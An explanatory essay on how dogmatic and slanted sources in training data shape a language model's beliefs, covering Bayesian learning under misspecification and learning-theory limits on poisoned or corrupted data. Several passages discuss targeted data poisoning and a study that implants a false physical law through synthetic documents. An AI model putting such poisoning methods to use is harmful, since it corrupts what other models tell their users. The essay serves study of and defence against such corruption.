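# How slanted and dogmatic data sources shape what trained models come to believe

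## Sources, slant, dogma and what it means for a model to believe something

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their factual knowledge from text that people wrote for other people, such as news, encyclopedias, forum posts and scientific papers. These writers disagree. Some make honest mistakes, some lean to one side, and some repeat a fixed claim whatever the facts are, as a state news agency may do about a war. A model is trained on all of this together, usually without labels showing which documents are reliable. What it comes to believe depends on how it learns, what kind of unreliable text is in its training data, and what we count as a belief.

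### How a model is trained and where its text comes from

Training repeats one exercise trillions of times. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty called log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, 0.2 gives 1.61, and 0.01 gives 4.61. In what is called a gradient step, the program works out whether raising or lowering each of the model's billions of adjustable numbers would reduce the loss, and shifts each number slightly in that direction. The calculation doesn't take truth into account, so the model is trained to predict false sentences in the data in the same way as true ones.

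Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models whose data and code are fully public. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest run, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Next came a run of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter one on long documents. Post-training came last and shaped how the models answer. In this stage, the models imitated example answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and went through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

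The general text comes from many sources, a source being a group of documents with a common origin, such as an outlet, an author or a website. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write the training data as a weighted sum. If source *i* produces text with distribution P_i and has weight k_i, the model trains on

P = k_1 P_1 + k_2 P_2 + … + k_n P_n, where the weights add up to 1,

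and training searches for the parameters with the lowest expected loss on that sum. The weight k_i is the source's mixture share. Developers choose it. They often sample in proportion to how much text each source has, but they also raise the weight of material they consider good, Wikipedia being the usual example.

Training corpora differ a great deal in their mix of sources. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reused the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, gives that corpus's makeup as 76.07% Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 13.57% scientific PDFs and 0.04% Wikipedia. A much smaller research corpus in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) is 6.0% Wikipedia, 11.9% Reddit and 8.8% news. These labels are too coarse to show the share of any one newspaper or propaganda site, because Common Crawl contains a vast number of separate outlets.

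### What a document is worth as evidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Bayes' rule gives the odds a learner should hold after seeing some evidence E. In the odds form that Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets out, it reads

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The vertical bar means "given". The last fraction is the odds before the evidence. The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true. Liang's example is a medical condition that 1% of people have, with a test that comes back positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 19. The odds before the test were 1 to 99, so afterwards they are 19 to 99, a probability of only about 16%.

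The same rule applies to documents. If honest documents give the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is, then one honest document that gives A has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A learner that starts at even odds moves to odds of 4 to 1, so its probability for A rises from 50% to 80%.

A dogmatic source makes the same claim whether or not the claim is true, so P(says B | A true) = P(says B | B true). The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds do not change however many documents repeat the claim. A slanted source's statements do depend on the facts, but they are shifted or selected in one direction. The table gives illustrative numbers for a source slanted towards B.

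| Source | Gives B if A is true | Gives B if B is true | A document giving B multiplies the odds of A by | A document giving A multiplies the odds of A by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 4 |
| Slanted towards B | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 8 |
| Dogmatic | 100% | 100% | 1 | (never happens) |

The slanted source is still useful to a reader who knows how it is slanted. Its usual line is weak evidence, and a statement against that line is stronger evidence than an honest document would be. But even an ideal Bayesian learner can fail if it mistakes the source for an honest one, because it will then multiply the odds of A by 0.25 with every document it reads.

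In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, the economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) define slant as a systematic difference in how outlets turn facts into reports. Slant in this sense is relative. One outlet is to the right of another, and it makes sense to speak of an unbiased centre only in special cases. They separate distortion, which includes false reports and the hiding of news, from filtering, which is the choice of which true facts to print. Some distortion is harmless to an informed reader. If an outlet always adds ten to a casualty count, a reader who knows this can subtract ten. Readers can't correct for a dogmatic source in this way, because its reports contain no information about the facts.

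Their example of filtering is a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003. Only Fox News mentioned eight captured Iraqis, only the *New York Times* reported the anger of local people, and only Al Jazeera reported civilian bodies at the hospital. All of these details could be true, so a fact-checker going sentence by sentence might find nothing wrong in any of the three reports. A learner would still have to estimate how probable each selection of facts was under each view of what happened. Filtering becomes dogma when an outlet can always find some true fact that favours B and always prints it, because its reports then give the reader no evidence about whether B is true.

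Three other things can look like dogma. Random error is the easiest to tell apart from it. Honest documents in the example are wrong only 20% of the time, so correct documents outweigh the errors as more accumulate. An honest minority view is harder to distinguish, since the people who hold it may repeat B for years. But they would have written A if their evidence had been different, so their saying B is some evidence for B. Deliberate poisoning differs in its purpose, because somebody plants documents to change what a model learns. The planted text may well be dogmatic, but most dogmatic text is written for human readers, and much of it is older than language models.

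### Limits and lock-in

A limit is the state that a learner's beliefs approach as the amount of data grows without bound. The simplest case has only honest documents. Liang shows that after *t* independent signals, each correct with probability *q*, of which *n* point to A, a learner who began with probability *p* for A should now assign it

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × ((1 − q)/q)^(2n − t)).

The exponent 2n − t is the number of A-documents minus the number of B-documents. With q = 0.8, each extra A-document in this lead multiplies the odds of A by 4, so a lead of five turns even odds into 1,024 to 1. If A is true, the lead keeps growing and the probability of A approaches 1.

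A learner's beliefs might instead approach the wrong answer, or never settle. They might also approach a source-dependent limit, where the answer depends on which source the context suggests, however much data the learner has seen. For example, the learner might answer A after the opening of an encyclopedia entry and B after the masthead of the dogmatic outlet.

A belief is locked in if good later evidence does not correct it, or if correcting it takes far more evidence than produced it. Under Bayes' rule, five honest documents for A cancel a lead of five honest documents for B, so a learner that needs five thousand is locked in. A belief that rests on a million sound documents should take a lot of evidence to overturn, so needing a lot is not by itself a sign of a fault.

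### Three ways a model can "believe" B

A chatbot writing a pamphlet for a flat-earth society will give a high probability to "flat" after "the Earth is". When asked in another conversation to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney, it will treat the Earth as a globe. The model believes the Earth is flat if belief means high probability in one context, but not if belief means an answer that it gives and reasons from across contexts. A third definition is based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a "truth probe", to separate true statements from false ones using these activations. Under this definition, the model believes whatever its activations represent as true.

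*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares a model's behaviour in character with its probe readings. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play historical figures and tested it on claims that those people would have accepted but that are false today. A model playing Aristotle, for instance, will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per figure, the model adopted the identity in 98.4% of checks. But when the researchers challenged a claim it had just made in character, it stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time, and it reasoned from such claims in 34.5% of follow-up questions. On the probe, where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the claims moved up by 0.05. With a heavier method, which trains the character in from a written description of its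 voice and worldview, the model defended the claims 62.3% of the time and reasoned from them 70.1% of the time, but the probe reading still moved by only 0.124, much less than the behaviour had changed.

A model can also use a claim in one task and reject it in another. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents describing a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. They therefore measure how deeply a model believes a claim by how widely it applies the claim, how well the claim holds up when challenged, and how closely the model's internal representation of the claim resembles that of real knowledge.

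Probes alone can't reliably settle such cases. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a scripted conversation about machine consciousness to Google's Gemma 3. By the end, their factuality measure had reversed for answers to questions on that topic, but not for basic science facts. Slocum and colleagues found that standard probes often marked a falsehood as true when a prompt had only told the model to accept it, even though the model stopped asserting the falsehood under pressure. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that an internal representation should meet four conditions to count as belief-like (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), partly because any one of them alone can mislead.

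For questions about training data, the most workable definition of belief is consistent behaviour. A model believes something if it gives that answer, and reasons from it, across many phrasings and contexts. This is close to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's definition, quoted in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), that a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. Requiring the model to reason from the answer as well excludes text it can merely reproduce.

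There is decent evidence that the notion of a model's belief describes something real, at least in strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often changed their decisions when the same choice was framed as a bet. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also reports that larger models pass consistency checks more often.

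This consistency has limits. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models reported came from differences in the reasoning that preceded the question. A prompt can also change a model's beliefs. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. They found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, although it dropped less plausible roles as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. They interpret the Qwen case as a real change of belief within the conversation.

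Some philosophers would deny that models have beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every representation is a belief, because a belief is defective if it is false. Log loss imposes no such standard on a model's representations. The behavioural definition doesn't settle this dispute and doesn't need to, because a model that consistently answers and reasons from B will mislead its users whether or not B counts as a belief.

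### One question, one dogmatic source

Take a question whose true answer is A. Honest documents give A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time; if B were true, they would do the reverse. One dogmatic source gives B in every document, and its mixture share is *e*. The fraction of all documents that give B is then

0.2 × (1 − e) + e = 0.2 + 0.8e.

With e = 10%, 28 of every 100 documents state B. Of these, 18 come from honest writers who got it wrong and 10 from the dogmatic source. The statement "B" by itself looks the same in both, but the surrounding text may differ. A house style, a byline or a web address can suggest where a document came from. Next-token training tends to reproduce the frequencies in its data, and it can reproduce different frequencies after different cues.

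Can such a source, at some share *e*, fix a trained model's belief on B, or leave it believing A in some contexts and B in others? Can good evidence that arrives later undo either result?

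## When a Bayesian learner ends at the wrong answer or at none

An ideal Bayesian learner is a good test case because Bayes' rule uses all the evidence a document provides. If such a learner wrongly comes to believe B, the cause is either its prior assumptions or the data. Neural networks may not update this way, but they still can't determine whether A is true from data that leaves an ideal learner unable to do so.

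### The case for optimism

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage argued that a Bayesian who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the signals carry information about it. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) restates this as a theorem about two people who watch the same endless stream of signals. If both know how often each signal occurs in each state of the world, and these frequencies differ between states, then both learn the true state and so come to agree, however different their initial beliefs were.

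David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Their learners assign probabilities to whole infinite sequences of data. The main condition, called mutual absolute continuity, is that any event with probability zero for one learner also has probability zero for the other. The largest gap between their probabilities for any future event then shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and each learner is certain in advance that this will happen.

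QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, gives the proof. It tracks the ratio of the probabilities the two learners gave to the data so far. One of the learners expects this ratio to stay the same on average, and a positive quantity with that property must converge. Once the ratio has settled at a positive number, new data no longer favour one learner's forecasts over the other's, which is only possible if the forecasts agree.

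The lecture also simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The coin really lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. The gap between their forecasts for the whole future narrows more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes the theorem as agreement among all rational agents who are "not too opinionated". For a learner trying to find out whether A or B is true, though, this optimistic result depends on three premises. The learner must give the true answer some prior probability. It must know what a report means, including how often reports are wrong and in which direction. The data must also identify the answer, meaning that the long-run reports would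 differ depending on whether A or B is true. A dogmatic source can make the last two premises fail.

### Zero prior probability

Relatively few honest reports can overcome a low prior. A learner who starts at one in a million reaches about even odds once A-reports lead by ten, and about a million to one once they lead by twenty. No number of reports can raise a prior of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and zero times anything is zero.

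In QuantEcon's example, two people watch the same coin, one certain that it lands heads 30% of the time and the other certain of 75%. Neither ever changes their mind, so their forecasts for the next flip stay 45 percentage points apart. Liang points out that a standard guarantee of Bayesian learning, proved by the mathematician Joseph Doob in 1949, does not cover truths to which the prior gave zero probability. If a learner is certain that some quantity equals zero, the guarantee does not cover any other value.

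When the possibilities form a continuum, a learner can give the exact truth zero probability and still learn. For example, someone who thinks a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1 gives each exact number zero probability, but every small interval around the true value has positive probability. QuantEcon notes that learning can still fail under this condition in models with infinitely many dimensions. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that a posterior (the learner's probabilities after seeing the data) can go wrong even when the prior gives positive probability to every region around the truth, however small.

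As long as a dogmatic source's B-reports have some chance of occurring when A is true, no finite number of them can lower a Bayesian learner's probability for A to zero. If the learner has ruled A out completely, it must have started with a prior of zero.

### A model that leaves out the truth

A learner can give A a fair prior and still go wrong because it misunderstands the reports. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, call a learner's model misspecified if its prior leaves out the process that really produces the data. In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance, not knowing that more ordinary performances tend to follow unusually good or bad ones. The instructor attributes the change to the praise or criticism, and no amount of teaching experience corrects this,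 because the instructor never considers the possibility that praise and criticism make no difference.

In the running example, a natural misspecified learner does not account for dogmatic sources and treats every report as independent and 80% accurate. It therefore expects 20% B-reports if A is true and 80% if B is true. With a dogmatic source at e = 0.4, the actual rate when A is true is 52%.

On a logarithmic scale, each B-report moves this learner's odds by ln 4 towards B and each A-report moves them back by the same amount, so the average drift towards B is

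(0.52 − 0.48) × ln 4 = 0.04 ln 4 ≈ 0.055 per report.

After 1,000 reports, B-reports lead by 40 on average. A lead of 40 gives odds of 4^40, or about 10^24 to 1, so the learner is typically near certain of B, the wrong answer. The lead has a standard deviation of about 32, so A is still ahead in roughly one run in ten, usually by enough that the learner is near certain of A. After 10,000 reports, A is ahead in about one run in 30,000.

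The drift changes direction when B-reports make up half of the total. Setting 0.2 + 0.8e = 0.5 gives e = 0.375, where e is the dogmatic source's share of the documents. The naive learner still finds A if the share is below this threshold, but becomes certain of B if it is above. The source can therefore determine what this learner believes while supplying well under half of the documents, because honest writers' mistaken reports also count toward the majority for B.

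The general rule uses a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *p* gives the true probabilities of the possible reports and *q* gives the probabilities under some hypothesis, then

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible reports *x*. This is the extra log loss, on average per report, from predicting with *q* instead of with the true probabilities. It is zero only if the two match. In the example, the hypothesis that A is true has a divergence of 0.252 from the real stream of reports, and the hypothesis that B is true has a divergence of 0.196. The difference is 0.055, which is exactly the drift. Liang derives this for any pair of hypotheses: the log odds between them grow in proportion to the number of signals, at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences.

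Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that with more than two hypotheses, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of them under certain conditions. In the version Liang gives, these are the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models that no finite list of parameters can describe. The same rule therefore holds for a bigger set of hypotheses, although that set may well contain one closer to the truth.

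Closeness in this sense can be quite different from ordinary closeness. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a learner sees signals *a* and *b*. It believes that at least 75% of signals are *a* if A is true, and that nearly all, say at least 99%, are *b* if B is true. If 24.5% of the signals are in fact *a*, the observed frequency is much nearer to B's 1% than to A's 75%, but the learner ends up certain of A. It rejects B because it was overconfident about how clean the evidence for B would be. The divergence penalises a hypothesis very heavily for events that are almost impossible under it, and the many *a*-signals are such events under B.

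A misspecified learner also doesn't notice that anything is wrong. Liang describes one that is certain signals are right with probability *q* and then sees only *a*. It becomes more and more certain of A and keeps predicting that some of the next signals will be *b*, even as the sequence becomes extremely improbable under its own model. The naive learner in the running example does the same. Once certain of B, it expects 80% of future reports to say B, sees 52%, and attributes the shortfall to chance, however long it lasts. An outside observer who compared its forecasts with the data would quickly find the problem.

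If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle. Berk gives an example in which the posterior doesn't converge in any sense. In the running example, such a case occurs at e = 0.375, where A-reports and B-reports are equally common. The lead of one over the other then changes like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. It keeps returning to zero, but its typical size grows, reaching around 100 after 10,000 reports. By then, the learner is more than 99% certain of one answer or the other in about 98% of runs. However many reports it reads, it keeps swinging between near certainty of A and near certainty of B.

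An exact tie is a special case, and Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point even though the model is wrong. Instability matters more when the learner's own actions affect what it sees. Esponda and colleagues describe a 1991 result by Yaw Nyarko about a monopolist who chooses between two prices and weighs two models of demand, both wrong. The price never settles, because each choice produces sales data that shift the beliefs behind the next choice. A learner that picks its next documents based on what it already believes might have the same problem, though one reading a fixed collection of text doesn't.

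### What the learner has to know about the source

The naive learner fails because its model doesn't allow for a dogmatic source. The table shows the results for learners that do allow for one, using the same stream in which 52% of reports say B. All of them know that honest reports are 80% accurate.

| What the learner knows about the dogmatic source | Share of B-reports possible if A is true | Share of B-reports possible if B is true | Conclusion from 52% |
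|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know that it exists | 20% | 80% | B |
| It always says B, and its share is 40% | 52% | 88% | A |
| It always says B, share unknown | 20% to 100% | 80% to 100% | A |
| Neither its direction nor its share | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | Undecided |

The learner who knows both the direction and the share moves towards A at 0.39 per report on the logarithmic scale, about seven times as fast as the naive learner moves towards B, even though most of the reports it reads favour B. Each A-report still multiplies the odds of A by 4, while a B-report changes them much less, because the learner expected many B-reports whichever answer was true.

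Here the learner can rule out B by knowing only which answer the source pushes. If B were true, 80% of reports would say B even without the source, and a source that pushes B can only raise that figure, so the observed 52% is too low. This works as long as the source's share is below 75%. At a share of 80%, for instance, 84% of reports would say B, which would fit equally well with B being true and the source's share being only 20%.

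The learner in the last row can't tell whether A or B is true, whatever the share. For example, a stream with 52% B-reports fits two accounts. In one, A is true and 40% of reports come from a source that always says B (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.52). In the other, B is true and 35% come from a source that always says A (0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52). Both accounts predict the same stream, so the reports can't distinguish them.

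### When the data fit both answers

Acemoglu and colleagues worked out what a Bayesian believes in this situation, using a basic model with two states, A and B, and two signals. The learner doesn't know how often each signal appears in either state, so it spreads its prior over the possible frequencies. The important assumption is full support, which means that in each state every frequency between 0 and 1 has positive prior density. They defend it by pointing to the learner who blames bad luck forever, who gives no weight to the possibility that the signals work differently and so can't accept it even when the evidence is overwhelming.

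With full support, the learner eventually knows the long-run frequency ρ of the signals, and sampling noise drops out. Its final belief is

P(A | all data) = 1 / (1 + [P(B) / P(A)] × [f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ)]),

where f_A(ρ) is the density that the learner's prior gave to the frequency ρ in case A is true, and f_B(ρ) is the same for B. Everything depends on the ratio of these densities at the one frequency that occurs. The data supply ρ and nothing else, so the rest of the answer comes from the prior.

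Suppose the learner knows neither which answer the source pushes nor what share of reports is slanted, and considers every share equally likely whichever answer is true. If it also thinks the source is equally likely to push A or B, the observed 52% is equally likely under either answer, so the learner keeps the probability it started with. If it thinks the source is three times as likely to push B as A, it goes from 50% to 75% for A, and more reports don't move it further. A learner with the opposite suspicion goes to 25% and stays there. Even if 90% of reports said B, a learner that started at 50% with no view about direction would reach only 80% for B.

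These learners are consistent with Blackwell and Dubins because they agree completely about future data. They all predict that 52% of coming reports will say B, but they disagree about why. Liang makes the same point about the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which forecasts of the signals merge but beliefs about the state may not. A learner can therefore predict text well without having worked out which answer is true.

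A small amount of suspicion protects against false certainty. Suppose the naive learner starts 99% sure that all reports are honest and leaves 1% for a dogmatic source whose direction and share of the reports are unknown. After 100 reports, 52 of them for B, the odds in favour of a dogmatic source are about 500,000 to 1. The learner stops believing that all reports are honest and returns to being undecided between A and B. This is better than being certain of B, but the learner still hasn't found the right answer, A.

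Acemoglu and colleagues explain why beliefs can reverse like this with an example about nuclear inspections. Radioactive residue at one site suggests a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites looks like proof. But if inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. The paper mentions a biased source as another such case, because a great many signals in favour of one interpretation can make people suspicious of where the signals come from.

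The paper's central result is that small doubts about the signals can lead to large disagreements. Suppose one learner is almost sure that signals are right 75% of the time and another is almost sure of 76%, each with a margin too narrow to include the other's figure. Both also give a tiny probability to the signals being meaningless. If the signals turn out to be right 75% of the time, the first learner becomes nearly certain of the true state. The second sees a frequency it had considered very unlikely, concludes that the signals are worthless, and goes back to its prior. Each is nearly sure beforehand that it will learn the truth and that the other won't. With priors of 1/3 and 2/3 for state A, their final beliefs differ by about 1/3 or more whatever the data are, and each expects a gap of about 5/9.

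This construction is rather artificial. A sensible learner who expected 76% and saw 75% would just adjust its estimate of the accuracy. The paper partly answers this objection by showing that disagreement can also persist when more *a*-signals never count against A, although disagreement is then no longer close to certain. The more realistic result concerns the tails of the prior, meaning how quickly its density falls for frequencies far from the one the learner expects.

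Suppose a learner expects signals to be right 80% of the time, but they are right only 60% of the time. If A is true, 60% of the signals are *a*, which is 20 points from the 80% the learner expected under A and 40 points from the 20% it expected under B. With a polynomial tail whose density falls with the square of the distance, the density under A is (40/20)² = 4 times the density under B. Starting from even odds, the learner therefore ends at 80% belief in A, however confident it was in its original figure. With a normal distribution, whose tails fall faster than exponentially, the ratio is about 400 if the standard deviation is 10 points. The ratio grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks, so the learner ends up almost certain of A, in agreement with anyone who had expected 60% from the start.

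Polynomial tails appear in a common situation, when a learner assumes a normal distribution but is unsure of its width. Most readers are in this position when they judge how reliable the news is. But the lasting disagreement in this case also shrinks as the two learners' expectations about accuracy get closer, so the problem is much milder than the 75% and 76% example suggests.

Two learners can also agree after a moderate amount of data and still end in lasting disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the learners would agree without doubts about the signals, then with small enough doubts their beliefs come close together and stay close for any chosen length of time before they separate. A few signals give only coarse information, which both learners interpret in the same way. The small differences between their models matter only once they know the frequency precisely. In a version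 of the example above where the learners know the accuracy to about three decimal places, the expected disagreement falls for roughly the first 30 signals and then rises towards 5/9.

### The reply from many questions

Real learners read about thousands of questions, and the same outlets cover many of them. This can restore identification, even for a reader who can't tell which document came from which outlet.

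Suppose the dogmatic source supplies 40% of the reports on every question it covers and always gives the answer that flatters its government. Where that answer is false, 52% of reports give it, as before. Where it is true, most of the honest reports give it too, and the figure is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 88%. A reader who goes through many questions will find some near 52% and others near 88%. Under the rival account, in which a source with a 35% share always gives the unflattering answer, the figures would be 52% where the flattering answer is true and 13% where it is false. The 88% questions rule out that account, so the reader can conclude that the flattering answer is false on the 52% questions.

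The reader doesn't need to know beforehand how accurate honest writers are. If a source pushes the flattering answer, the two frequencies add up to one plus the source's share, so frequencies of 0.52 and 0.88, which sum to 1.4, imply a share of 40%. If the source pushes the other way, they add up to one minus its share. Once the reader knows the share, they can work out the honest writers' accuracy from the gap between the frequencies.

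The method depends on conditions that Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis helps make precise. Their learners are sure to find the truth if the signal frequencies they consider possible under A don't overlap with those they consider possible under B. Many questions can create that separation only if the source behaves the same way across them. If its share and direction can change freely from one question to the next, each new question adds unknowns and the reader gains nothing. Honest writers also have to be right more often than wrong. If the reader allows that they might be right only 20% of the time, the same two frequencies fit a world in which every answer is reversed.

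The source must also sometimes be right. If it covers only questions where the flattering answer is false, each of those questions shows 52%. The reader then again has two accounts that fit equally well, unless something else about the documents reveals the source.

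## How much corrupted data any learning method can withstand

A Bayesian learner's success depends on what it assumes about its sources. Learning theorists have asked more broadly how well any method can do, whatever its assumptions, if someone else controls part of the data. The answer depends heavily on whether the learner can tell which documents came from the same source.

### One pooled dataset

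Most of this work uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a definition of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An unknown rule gives the right answer to every question. The learner receives randomly drawn questions with their answers and has to produce its own rule. The error of this rule is the probability that it gets a new question wrong, when that question is drawn from the same distribution as the examples. A method PAC-learns a set of rules if, given enough examples, it can make the error as small as we like ("approximately correct") with a probability as close to 1 as we like ("probably"). It has to do this for every rule in the set and every distribution of questions.

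Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, added an adversary. With probability *a*, each example is replaced by anything the adversary likes, and the adversary knows both the right rule and the learner's method. They proved that no method can then guarantee an error below

a / (1 − a),

however much data and computing time it has. At a = 0.1 this is 0.111.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical data. In a simplified version, one question makes up a ninth of all honest examples, and its correct answer is A in one world and B in the other. Of every 100 examples, 90 are honest, and 10 of those give the correct answer to this question. The adversary fills the remaining 10 with the wrong answer to the same question. In both worlds, the data then contains ten As and ten Bs for this question. Whichever answer the learner chooses is wrong in one of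 the worlds, and there it gets a ninth of the honest examples wrong.

The limit rises to 2a in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), where the adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace. This adversary can remove right answers as well as add wrong ones. If a question appears in 20 of every 100 examples, changing ten of them produces a tie between right and wrong answers, and the learner's error in one of the worlds is 0.2.

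These limits are close to what a learner can achieve. Bshouty and colleagues showed that any error above 2a is attainable if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the rules can produce. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that searching for the rule that agrees with the most examples works against both adversaries. This search can take impractically long to compute.

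A learner can do somewhat better by not committing to an answer. If it tosses a coin on the disputed question, it is wrong half the time in each world, instead of always wrong in one of them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that randomised answers halve the first limit, to 0.056 at *a* = 0.1. Against the stronger adversary, the limit falls from 2*a* to 1.5*a*, or to *a* if the learner knows how often each question comes up. These figures may be the fairer comparison for language models, which also give probabilities. Even with this improvement, the learner still doesn't know the answer to the disputed question.

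Random mistakes do far less damage than an adversary's. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied examples whose answers are flipped independently with a fixed probability. Many rules remain learnable to any accuracy as long as that probability is below one half. The adversary does more harm with fewer examples because it concentrates them all on one question and always gives the same wrong answer.

A dogmatic source can behave in much the same way without any intention of fooling a learner. In the running example, it needs 37.5% of the documents on a question to cancel the honest majority for A. Its share of the whole corpus can be much smaller. If a source with overall share *a* writes only about this question, it reaches 37.5% of the documents on it when the question takes up

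a / (0.6 × (1 − a))

of the honest documents. For a = 0.1%, this is about 0.17%. A source that supplies one document in a thousand can therefore produce a tie on a question that one honest document in 600 discusses.

A low average error is weak evidence that any particular belief is sound, because poisoning aimed at one rare question would barely change the learner's overall error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic results concern the overall error rate and do not cover attacks on particular test cases. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) finds that under such attacks the smallest achievable increase in error is about √(dη), where η is the corrupted share and *d* the VC dimension. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, that is roughly 0.1, a hundred times the corrupted share. Achieving this requires the learner to randomise its answers,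 since Steve Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that a little poisoning can push a deterministic learner's error close to 1.

### Documents grouped by source

A learner can withstand corrupted data much better if it knows which documents come from the same source. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) considers *N* sources with *m* examples each. An adversary rewrites some of the sources completely, and the learner doesn't know which. As long as fewer than half are corrupt, there is a method whose error approaches the best possible as *m* grows.

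Their Theorem 1 says how fast. If *k* sources are honest and a fraction *a* is corrupt, then with high probability

error − best possible error ≤ 2 s(km) + 6a s(m).

Here s(n) bounds how far any rule's error on *n* honest examples is likely to be from its true error, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The first term is the error that comes from having only *km* honest examples, which would remain even if the learner knew which sources to trust. The second term is the error added by not knowing which ones to trust. Error rates on an honest source can be estimated from *m* examples only to within about s(m), so a corrupt source can hide a distortion of that size.

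For every pair of sources, the method finds the rule whose error rates on the two sources differ most. This difference, called the discrepancy, serves as the distance between them. The method keeps a source if at least half of the other sources are within a chosen distance of it, then pools the kept sources and picks the rule with the fewest errors on them. Honest sources pass because they resemble one another, and a corrupt source can pass only if it resembles at least one honest source, which limits the harm it can do. The method doesn't require the number of corrupt sources as an input.

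With ten sources, three of them corrupt, and m examples per source, the bound is 2 s(7m) + 1.8 s(m). If s(n) = 1/√n, the bound is 0.26 when m is 100, 0.026 when m is 10,000 and 0.0026 when m is a million.

Now suppose that one question takes up three sevenths of the honest examples, and that the three corrupt sources contain only examples of that question, all with the wrong answer. If the learner merges the sources, 30% of all examples give the right answer, A, and 30% give the wrong one, B. This is the same tie as before, and choosing wrongly results in an error of 43%. If the learner keeps the sources separate, the tie disappears. The rule that outputs A makes no errors on an honest source and is wrong on every example from a corrupt one, so the distance between an honest source and a corrupt one is 1. Each corrupt source is close to only two of the other nine, so the method drops all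 three.

The same documents therefore lead to failure or success depending on whether the learner is given the source of each one. Konstantinov and colleagues prove this in general. For any learner that merges the sources first, there is a case in which its error exceeds a / (8(1 − a)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however many examples it has. With three corrupt sources in ten (a = 0.3), this bound is 0.054. It is conservative because it is designed to hold for samples of any size.

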